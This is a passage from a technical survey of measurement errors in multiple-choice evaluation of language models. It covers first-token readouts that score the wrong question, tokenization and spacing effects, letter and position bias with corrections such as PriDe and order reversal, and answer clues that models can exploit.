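*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which, unlike in the cases above, the readout scored a different question from the one the model was answering. One model writes a short note about a passage. A second model, the reader, sees the note but not the passage and answers a multiple-choice question about the passage. A third model sees the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. In the experiments, the same model played all three roles.

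The forecasting prompt quotes the reader's question in full, including its closing instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The forecasting question follows, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed answers. The readout compares the probabilities of these five numbers at the start of the reply.

In one example, the quoted question asks how a Japanese woman might feel after visiting the United States, and the correct answer is A, "her English was poor". Qwen3-4B, a small open model, replied with "A" and then, on a new line, "50". It answered the reader's question first and gave its forecast second, but the readout looked only at the first token. The probabilities there were:

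| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | about 1 |
| 5, the first token of "50" | 5.27 × 10⁻¹² |
| First tokens of all five numbers together | 5.36 × 10⁻¹² |

The last row is the option mass, which is about five in a trillion. Programs often hide such a small figure by renormalizing, which means dividing each option's probability by the option mass so that the results add up to 1:

renormalized probability = probability of the option / option mass

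Dividing by the option mass changes little when that mass is high. In the Jupiter example, where the option mass is 0.85, it raises B from 0.41 to 0.48. Here it gives 5.27 / 5.36, or 98%. The model therefore appears almost certain that 50 readers in 100 would answer correctly, although it was almost certain to write "A".

In this case the number at least matched the forecast that the model wrote next, but usually it didn't. Across 240 passages, the readout's top choice was 10 on 223 passages for Qwen3-4B and 236 for Qwen3-8B. When allowed to keep writing, Qwen3-4B forecast 50 on 167 passages and Qwen3-8B did so on 221.

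To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction to answer with a letter and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which they call an answer stem (unrelated to the stem of a question). The table shows how often a letter was the most probable first token on 64 questions, before and after the deletion, and the median option mass before and after prefilling.

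| Model | Letter on top | After deletion | Option mass | After prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 0% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 0% | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 0% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 50% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.933 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 72% | 2% | 0.39 | 0.888 |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 2% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |

The results of deleting the quoted instruction suggest that the instruction was the main cause. When only the list of options was deleted, a letter was still the most likely opening for 67% to 89% of questions on the Qwen3 models and SmolLM2. Phi-3 stopped opening with letters only when both the instruction and the list were deleted. Copying an answer from the note can't explain the letters, since Qwen3-4B still put a letter first on 58 of 60 questions whose notes were about an unrelated passage.

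### Whether the repaired forecast is any good

A high option mass shows that the model is about to give one of the permitted answers, but not that the answer is useful. To test the forecasts, Guo and colleagues used the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one passage on which the reader was right and one on which it was wrong. The AUC is the probability that the first has the higher forecast:

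AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Qwen3-4B's reader was right on 160 passages and wrong on 80, which makes 12,800 pairs of one success and one failure. The AUC is about 0.5 for random forecasts and 1 for forecasts that rank the success above the failure in every pair. Only the order counts, so a model that forecasts 90 for every success and 70 for every failure gets an AUC of 1.

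At the original position, the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models was 0.4929, no better than chance. Prefilling raised it to 0.6152. The gain of 0.1223 has a 95% interval from 0.0449 to 0.1993, although for Qwen3-14B alone the interval includes zero. Both readouts used the same five numbers and the same renormalization, so the gain came from moving the readout to a point where the model was about to give a forecast.

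Even so, 0.6152 means that the forecasts put only about 62 pairs in 100 in the right order. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every passage gets 0.25. Prefilling improved the Qwen3 average from 0.4749 to 0.2544, still slightly worse than that constant forecast. These models therefore forecast poorly even when the scores were read from the right part of the reply.

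Reading the forecast that the model wrote after its letter didn't work well either. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, the written numbers had an AUC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the probabilities after prefilling. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its forecasts could hardly rank them. Probabilities can contain more information than the written reply if the tester reads them in the right place.

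### The same error in a confidence estimator

Guo and colleagues found a related fault in lm-polygraph, a library that estimates how confident a model is in its answers. One of its methods, P(True), shows the model a question and the model's own answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". But it then reads the probability that the reply starts with "True".

The quoted MMLU question includes an instruction to reply with an option letter, and the Qwen3 models mostly did so. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options, they usually started their replies with "(A" or "(B". In both cases, the library looked for a word that the models weren't about to write. Across 500 questions from each test, the average AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA it was 0.185, so the estimator usually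 gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

The researchers tried two repairs. The first prefilled "The possible answer is (" and compared A with B, which raised the averages to 0.632 and 0.868. The second left the readout where it was and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This gave 0.660 and 0.860, even though the two words together had a median probability of at most about one in ten billion on MMLU.

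To see why the second repair works, write the probability of "True" as a product:

P(True) = M × R

M is the combined probability of "True" and "False", and R is the share of M that belongs to "True". Only R reflects the model's judgment of its answer. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, R alone had an AUC of 0.674. But M tended to be smaller when the answer was correct, which lowered the AUC of their product, the probability of "True", to 0.423.

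Renormalizing made the confidence estimate usable but did not improve the forecast, although the option mass was tiny in both. A low option mass is a reason to investigate a readout, but only comparing the score with known outcomes can show whether it is still informative.

Renormalizing can also change whether a model looks overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with and without renormalizing. Over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B on a test of sentiment in film reviews, the error was 0.891 without renormalizing and 0.066 with it. Published calibration figures are therefore hard to compare unless testers say which version they used.

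### Spaces and shared first tokens

A score can be read from the right position in the reply but for the wrong token. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "D" and " D" with a space in front as different tokens. After a prompt ending in "Answer:", the model would normally continue with " D", but if the prompt already includes the space after the colon, the next token is "D".

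Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that researchers use both conventions. They compared the two on 15 models and six benchmarks. Treating the space and letter as one token usually gave higher accuracy, by up to about 2.5 points on MMLU zero-shot and by more than 11 points for Qwen2.5 72B on HellaSwag. It also changed which model came first on MMLU:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space joined to the letter |
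|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The choice made no difference when the researchers numbered the options instead of lettering them, because the tokenizer kept the space separate from the digit.

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the templates for Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B ended without a space or line break, so the most probable first token was often a space. Adding a space to the prompt made a digit the most probable token on nearly every question.

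Several options can also share a first token. If a tokenizer splits " 10", " 30" and " 50" into a space followed by digits, all three begin with the same token. A readout that uses only the first token then gives them identical scores.

A change to the options can appear to fix this problem without fixing it. G-Eval, a method for rating summaries from 1 to 5, uses a prompt that ends in "Coherence:" with no space after it. On Qwen3-4B, the five digits had a combined probability of about 0.00001. Adding a space before each digit raised the combined probability to 0.994, but all five options now began with the same space token, so every summary got the same score. The program must also count a shared token only once. In another test, Guo and colleagues counted it separately for each of five options and got a total of 4.985, although a probability can't exceed 1.

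Scoring each option by the probability of all its tokens, rather than just the first, avoids the tie. The tester must also tokenize each option as a continuation of the actual prompt, because tokenizing it alone can produce a different first token.

### Three checks, and what a closed API permits

Testers can catch most of these errors by recording the option mass and the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and by reading a sample of full replies.

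Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning, because it means that on at least half the questions the model is more likely to start its reply with something other than one of the options. The check needs no answer key, so it also works for surveys and forecasts.

The most probable token shows what the model is about to write instead. A letter where the tester expects a number suggests the model is answering a quoted question, and a space suggests a faulty template. But a token can be ambiguous. In the forecasting test, Llama 3 8B's top token was "A" on 49 of 64 questions. The full replies showed that this was the article, in openings such as "A clever question!", although it had looked like an answer to the quoted question.

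A closed API lets outsiders use a company's model without access to its internals. Testers can always read the model's replies. If the API also lets them turn off random sampling, the first token of the reply is the most probable one. Testers can prefill the reply, meaning write its beginning themselves, only if the API allows it.

The option mass is harder to get because it requires probabilities. Some APIs return these for the 20 most probable tokens. If three of the four letters are among the 20, with a total probability of 0.900, and the least probable token on the list has a probability of 0.001, then the fourth letter has at most 0.001 and the option mass is between 0.900 and 0.901.

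Filling in missing values is riskier. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of survey answers, describes a procedure that keeps only the option letters among the 20 most likely tokens and renormalizes their probabilities. If no usable letter appears, it assigns every option the same probability. A model that was certain to refuse would then look perfectly undecided.

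If the API returns no probabilities, the tester can sample replies at the model's unmodified probabilities and calculate the share that start with a permitted answer. With 100 replies to the same prompt, the standard error of that share is at most five percentage points. That is too coarse to measure a small option mass, but enough to show that a model almost never starts with a permitted answer.

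## Preferences for certain letters and positions

Even when a program reads the right token, the letter it finds there may have little to do with the option beside it. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat (A), light (B), solar (C) and electrical (D). It answered A, which is correct, so a test that used only this order would have given it full marks. They then moved every option one place down the list, with the last going to the top, until each option had stood at each letter once. The model answered A all four times, so it chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

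The content of the options still had some effect on the model's answer. When "heat" was option B, the model gave it 44% of the probability and gave A 56%, so a modest preference for A was enough to determine the answer.

A model that favors option A may have a letter preference, which gives extra probability to the token "A" whatever text is beside it, or a position preference, which favors the first option whatever its label. Ordinary tests always label the first option A, so the two preferences look the same.

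### Telling the letter from the position

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward C, with 32.3%. The researchers then moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter, which changed accuracy (in percent) as follows:

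| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

In the original order, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat LLaMA-30B by 14 points. With every correct answer at A, it lost by 3.

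*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the correct answer can't separate a letter preference from a position preference, because the answer's letter and position change together. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the first, they shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C, so that a pure position preference would no longer favor any letter. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option text, which leaves only position preference.

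They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups (RStd). For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Because shuffling the letters barely reduced the bias and removing them eliminated most of it, they concluded that letter preference was a main cause. They also found position preference, but it varied irregularly between models and tasks.

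The evidence that the letters cause the bias is good for GPT-3.5 Turbo and weaker for the open models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and Llama 2 70B's bias rose slightly on MMLU. Removing the letters also meant scoring the open models by the length-normalized probability of each option's text, so the change in bias could come partly from the scoring method. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tried the shuffling test on 11 models and called it inconclusive because the change in bias varied so much between them. They also replaced the letters with symbols such as "$" and "&". Accuracy always fell and most models became more biased, so unfamiliar labels aren't a neutral substitute.

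Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that GPT-4 and InstructGPT changed their answers when the options were reordered, and they named position preference as a cause. Zheng and colleagues objected that this study never varied the letters, so it couldn't rule out letter preference. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conjectured that order matters most when a model is unsure between its leading options, and later evidence supports this.

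### Where newer models stand

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter on the English MMLU. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
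|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning greatly reduce the problem, and that models trained to reason at length before answering are almost unaffected. The table fits this conclusion for most models but not for GPT-5.2, whose largest gap comes with reasoning and five examples. Its gap also grew to 20.8 points when the questions were in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages with reasoning and no examples. The letters always ran from A to D, so the study can't distinguish a remaining bias toward letters from one toward positions.

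Ok and colleagues checked three closed models from 2026 and found that part of what looks like an effect of order is random variation. They asked each model the same MMLU questions twice in the same order and also in different orders:

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same order | Answer changed in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
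| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only one of the three models for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question did. The researchers detected no preference for a letter in any of the three. Option order has therefore become a minor problem for some of the strongest models on familiar English tests, but it is still a large one for small open models that answer directly.

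### How often answers change and where they land

A score such as RStd mixes how often a model changes its answer when the options move with how strongly those changing answers lean toward certain letters. Ok and colleagues separate the two algebraically.

If each question on a test has K options and is asked in K rotations, as in the radiator example, every option appears at every letter once. The flip rate, F, is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option text changes at least once across the rotations. When a model chooses the same text every time, it answers with each letter once, so that question adds equally to every letter's total. Only questions on which the chosen text changes can make the totals uneven.

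Let g be the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on a given letter. The share of all answers on that letter is:

f = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives:

f − 1/K = F × (g − 1/K)

Every letter's deviation from an even share is thus F times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation across the letters shrinks by the same factor:

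spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The spread is the standard deviation of f across the letters, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of g. Despite its name, the skew reflects letter and position preferences together, since a rotation doesn't separate them.

Two invented models with four options show why the distinction matters:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
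| Flip rate | 40% | 20% |
| Flipping questions' answers on A | 55% | 85% |
| On each of B, C and D | 15% | 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.346 |
| Spread of letter choices | 0.069 | 0.069 |

For Model X, the skew is √((0.30² + 3 × 0.10²)/4), or 0.173, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.069. Both models answer A 37% of the time and each other letter 21% of the time, so counting letters doesn't distinguish them. But Model X changes its answer on twice as many questions. Only questions where a model changes its answer can be right in one rotation and wrong in another, so accuracy could differ between two rotations by up to 40 points for Model X and 20 points for Model Y.

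The equation works without an answer key, but only if the orders are balanced, meaning that every option appears at every letter equally often. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of models specialized in choosing from a list, shows how unbalanced orders can mislead. One version processes the options in parallel, so their order can't affect its answer. Over 24 random orders of twelve options, none of its answers changed between right and wrong, yet its accuracy differed by 7 points between the best and worst positions of the correct option. Since this version can't prefer a position, the random orders must have caused the gap by placing the correct answers to easier questions in some positions more often than in others.

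Ok and colleagues applied the method to 41 checkpoints (released versions of open models) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Across checkpoint-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy, at −0.33.

Part of the −0.95 correlation follows from arithmetic. A model that flips on a question gets it wrong in at least one rotation, so a model with 95% accuracy over four rotations can flip on at most 20% of questions. This limit doesn't explain the whole correlation, because on four-option tests it has no effect at accuracies of 75% or below, where the correlation was still −0.88.

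Answers also seem to flip more often when a model is uncertain. When a question whose answer flipped was compared with one whose answer stayed the same, the gap between the probabilities of the top two letters was smaller for the flipped question about 85% of the time. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found the same pattern in models specialized in choosing from a list. Reordering mostly changed which of a model's highest-ranked options it chose, and flips were more common with more options. These results agree with Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, although neither study shows that uncertainty causes the flips.

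Testing only rotations also misses some flips. When Ok and colleagues tested checkpoints with all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations alone. The ranking of the checkpoints hardly changed.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) shows that a single bias score can be misleading. When the options were reordered, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 54.7% of MMLU questions if it answered directly and on 53.3% if it reasoned first, a difference within the margin of error. Its RStd, however, fell from 5.6 to 0.8 with reasoning. The model still changed its answer on over half the questions, although RStd alone would suggest that reasoning had nearly eliminated its sensitivity to order. Likewise, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer slightly more often than GPT-4.1 mini (22.5% against 20.3%) but had a much lower RStd (0.4 against 2.0).

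### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is the product of two parts, its general preference for that letter (the prior) and its belief in the option text that stands there:

P(letter in this order) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(text at that letter)

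The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Over a full set of rotations, every letter holds every text once. Averaging the logarithms over the rotations therefore adds the same amount of belief to each letter, and only the prior still differs between letters:

prior(letter) ∝ exp(average over rotations of log P(letter))

The correction divides each letter's probability by its prior:

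corrected P(text) ∝ P(letter holding that text) / prior(letter)

Suppose a model must choose between Saturn and Jupiter as the planet with the shortest day. With Saturn at A, it gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45, so it chooses Saturn. With Jupiter at A, it gives A 0.65 and B 0.35, so it chooses Jupiter. Averaging each letter's log probabilities across the two orders, then converting back and rescaling to sum to 1, gives a prior of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Dividing each probability by its letter's prior gives Saturn a score of 0.92 and Jupiter 1.13 in the first order. With this correction, the model chooses Jupiter in both orders.

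PriDe estimates the prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the average to the rest. With four options, a 5% share adds about 15% to the number of model runs, because each of those questions needs three extra runs. The method works without an answer key but requires the letter probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues approximated for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

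In practice PriDe lowers the skew but not the flip rate. The planet example worked perfectly because the prior came from the same question. An average prior doesn't fit every question, and the procedure doesn't force the answers in different orders to agree. Ok and colleagues found that 3.5% of questions stopped flipping after the correction and 2.7% started.

The estimated prior seems to capture a real preference, because dividing by it increased the skew when its values were deliberately assigned to the wrong letters.

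### Combining an order with its reversal

In another correction, the tester asks each question twice, the second time with the options reversed. For each option text, the tester multiplies the model's two probabilities, then chooses the text with the largest product. In the planet example, Jupiter gets 0.45 × 0.65, or 0.29, and Saturn gets 0.55 × 0.35, or 0.19. This method doubles the number of model runs and also needs probabilities.

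Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels out across the two orders, because each option gets one favorable and one unfavorable letter. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because an option that starts at A moves to D and benefits both times.

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on benchmarks with at least three options. In their results below, the "accuracy gap" is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. A question is "stably wrong" if the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means over checkpoint-benchmark pairs.

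| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap (points) | Accuracy (points) | Stably wrong questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and reversal narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only reversal makes the answers much more stable. Using both lowers both factors.

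The last column shows why a stable answer isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose a model chooses Saturn in three rotations and Jupiter, the correct answer, in one, which earns it a quarter of the marks for the question. If the correction makes the model always choose Saturn, it stops flipping but gets no marks. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping under reversal ended up with a consistently wrong answer. In nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

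A majority vote over a fixed set of orders returns one answer per question, so the flip rate is always zero, whether the answers are right or wrong. In *Rigel-Ladon*, voting over 24 orders raised one model's accuracy only from 73.8% to 75.2%, partly because the model got 14% of the questions wrong in every order. But Hanna and Feng found that reasoning combined with a vote over the rotations gave the highest accuracy in seven of their eight combinations of model and benchmark. This method takes one run per rotation but doesn't require the model's probabilities.

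### Removing the letters

The evaluation protocol in *ABCD* puts a dash in front of every option and requires the model to end its reply by repeating the chosen option in full. A small language model that measures sentence similarity then matches the reply to the closest option. Unlike the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the protocol scores a written reply, so the model can reason first and the tester needs no probabilities. In a timing test with one model, the protocol took about 3% longer than asking for a letter.

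*ABCD* reports a test that partly motivated the work. It used 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a randomly chosen "correct" one, so guessing would score about 25%. The correct answer had the same letter in each question as in the five solved examples before it. Some models scored above 95% because they picked up this pattern from the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and models answered with the full text of an option, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%.

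On five real benchmarks, the researchers moved the correct answer through every position and measured how much accuracy varied. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the variance with dashes was 0.33 times the variance with letters. But on four of the five benchmarks they also moved the correct answers in the solved examples, so this ratio partly reflects how well the protocol stops models from copying a pattern that ordinary tests don't contain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they left the examples alone, and the ratio was 0.49. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ratio was 0.99, so dashes brought no improvement on average.

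*ABCD* doesn't report flip rates or skew, so it isn't clear which one the protocol lowers more. When every option is marked with the same dash, a model can't prefer one label over another, but it can still favor the first option in the list. On GPQA, ten of the 13 models gave more consistent answers with dashes, which suggests fewer flips.

Matching replies to the options' texts can also introduce errors. When Hanna and Feng tested a similar procedure, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than with direct answers, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.1 points lower, partly because the program couldn't match many of Qwen's replies to an option.

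Hanna and Feng also tried showing the options one at a time and asking the model to rate each from 0 to 100. This removes the effect of order but also prevents the model from comparing the options. Llama 3.1 8B often gave several options the same top rating, so on 21.2% of MMLU questions a tie-breaking rule decided whether it was right. On questions with an option such as "all of the above", the four models scored 12 to 23 points lower than with direct answers.

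Options that refer to other options also complicate reordering. "Both A and B" changes meaning when the options at A and B change, and "all of the above" belongs at the end of the list. A tester has to rewrite these questions or leave them out before rotating the options, or some changes in the model's answers will occur because reordering broke the question.

### What reordering does to rankings

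Alzahrani and colleagues dealt with this by checking and rewriting the questions of three MMLU subjects by hand. They then shuffled the options and compared the ranking of 11 models before and after. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth as its accuracy dropped 8.3 points, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose four places. Going by the accuracies they list, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. The test had only about 300 questions, and several models were within three points of each other, so a few changed answers could reverse their order.

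Ok and colleagues studied rankings on a larger scale. On benchmarks with at least three options, 15.4% of checkpoint pairs changed order at least once across the rotations. Combining each order with its reversal lowered this to 10.6%. PriDe left it at 15.4%, even though it narrowed the accuracy gap between letters almost as much. A preference for A has little effect on a ranking if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, but answers that change with the order can move two models' scores in different directions.

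Flip rates can also show when rotating the answer options won't change a ranking. Between two rotations, a model's accuracy changes by at most its flip rate, so two models can swap places only if the gap between them is no larger than the sum of their flip rates. If one model flips on 4% of questions and the other on 6%, a model that leads by more than 10 percentage points will stay ahead under any rotation. This limit assumes the worst case, and most smaller leads will hold too.

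A ranking can also change because the prompt favors a letter. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to choose the letter of a sample answer in the instructions for an earlier version of their test. They removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to the permitted answers. The average score of the Polish model PLLuM-70B then rose from 39.4% to 57.1%, putting it ahead of another Polish model, Bielik-11B, which rose only from 55.0% to 55.8%. The researchers made both changes at once, so removing the sample may account for only part of the gain.

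## Clues in the answer options

Shuffling the options cancels out a preference for A, but the option texts still contain information that the stem doesn't. For example, a model asked "Which whole number x satisfies x³ − 4x = 105?" without options has to find the number itself. With the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can put each one into the equation and see that 5 fits, because 125 − 20 = 105. It can also eliminate 4 and 6, because 105 is odd and so x must be odd.

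A model can sometimes find the answer without seeing the question. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only these four options. It correctly chose the car engine, but its stated reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

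Length can also be a clue to the correct option. Question writers may add details and qualifications to put that option beyond dispute, which makes it longer than the distractors.

### Tests without the question

A stem-free test shows the model the options but not the question. If the options contained no clues, the model could do no better than always choosing the most common correct letter. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models this way on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models clearly beat that baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the distractors. Differences in style between the two may have revealed the correct endings.

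The researchers then tested memorization as one possible explanation. They showed the models each question with the correct text beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline. The models showed almost no sign of remembering the letters. But the test can't detect a model that remembers the correct text, since all four texts are the same.

The models also judged the options one at a time, saying whether each was correct. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw all four together, so they were probably comparing the options.

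Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 70B wrote a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these, the model's question meant the same as the original.

If a model scores above chance when it sees only the answer options, the options contain information it can use. This doesn't show that the model relies on that information when it also sees the question. Suppose a model scores 80% with the question and 50% without it. It may know the answers to all the questions it got right from the options alone, in which case the clues added nothing to the 80%. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

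Even if a model scores at chance when it sees only the options, they may still help it answer the question. A model can't pick the right answer from the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 alone, but they make the equation much easier to solve. To detect this help, a tester has to compare answers to the same question with and without options.

Testers can check video benchmarks in a similar way by removing the video and keeping the question and options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports this test for Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, Gemini scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it. A simple rule that used only the text of the question and options, with no language model, scored 29.7%. Across the six benchmarks, Gemini kept about half its score without the video, although some of that came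 from guessing and from general knowledge about the question.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models' answers on 15 benchmarks with and without options. The models ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's o3, and the benchmarks included MMLU, graduate-level science, school mathematics and economics. The researchers removed questions that make sense only with options, such as those containing "Which of the following", and questions whose answers their program couldn't grade as free text.

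They presented the questions in these ways:

| What the model saw | How it answered |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasoned, then chose an option |
| Question only | Reasoned, then gave a free-text answer |
| Question and options together | Reasoned, then chose an option |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Chose a letter immediately, or reasoned again if it was a reasoning model |
| Any of the formats with options, with one option replaced by "No other option is correct" | As in the original format |

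Reasoning models are trained to write out a chain of thought before every answer. They can't choose a letter immediately, so they reasoned a second time in the fourth format.

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. The gap was generally larger for reasoning models. For o3, however, it must have been less than 23 points, because o3 already scored 77.3% in free text.

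Some of the gap comes from guessing. To remove that part, the researchers calculate a measure they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. For a model that scores 80% with four options and 60% in free text:

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

The result is 10 percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows what it measures:

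E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The expression in brackets is the free-text score plus what blind guessing would add. In the example, that is 60 points plus a quarter of the remaining 40, or 70. The model scored 80, so guessing does not explain the other 10 points. With ten options, guessing would add only 4 points, and the same two scores would give an E of 16.

E was positive for nearly every model, and reasoning models generally had the highest values. Raman and colleagues interpret a positive E as accuracy that comes from the options and not from knowledge. But E doesn't distinguish clever use of the options from several other causes. For example, a model may make a small calculation error and then pick the nearest option. This happened on about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, and on 86% of such questions for Gemma 3 12B, which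 isn't a reasoning model.

Grading errors also affect E. The free-text grader compared numbers and formulas by fixed rules, and it marked an answer wrong if it included extra digits that were incorrect. Every acceptable answer that such a grader rejects lowers A_FT and raises E.

E is also hard to compare between models because A_MC can't exceed 100%, which limits E to at most (1 − 1/k)(1 − A_FT). For o3, this maximum is about 17 points on four-option questions. The maximum is higher for models with lower free-text scores, so a low E for a strong model doesn't show that it makes less use of the options.

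The fourth format in the table tests whether it matters when the model reasons. The model finishes reasoning before it sees the options and must then choose immediately, so it has little opportunity to work backwards from the options or eliminate any. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-text performance under this condition.

Qwen2.5-32B often reached the right answer in free text and then picked the wrong letter. To avoid counting such failures as a lack of ability, the researchers gave a model credit if either its free-text answer or its later choice was right. They also subtracted what each model could gain from the options alone. They could test only the non-reasoning models and the Qwen3 models this way, since Qwen3's reasoning can be switched off for the second step. Even with these adjustments, all but one of them did better when they saw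 the options from the start.

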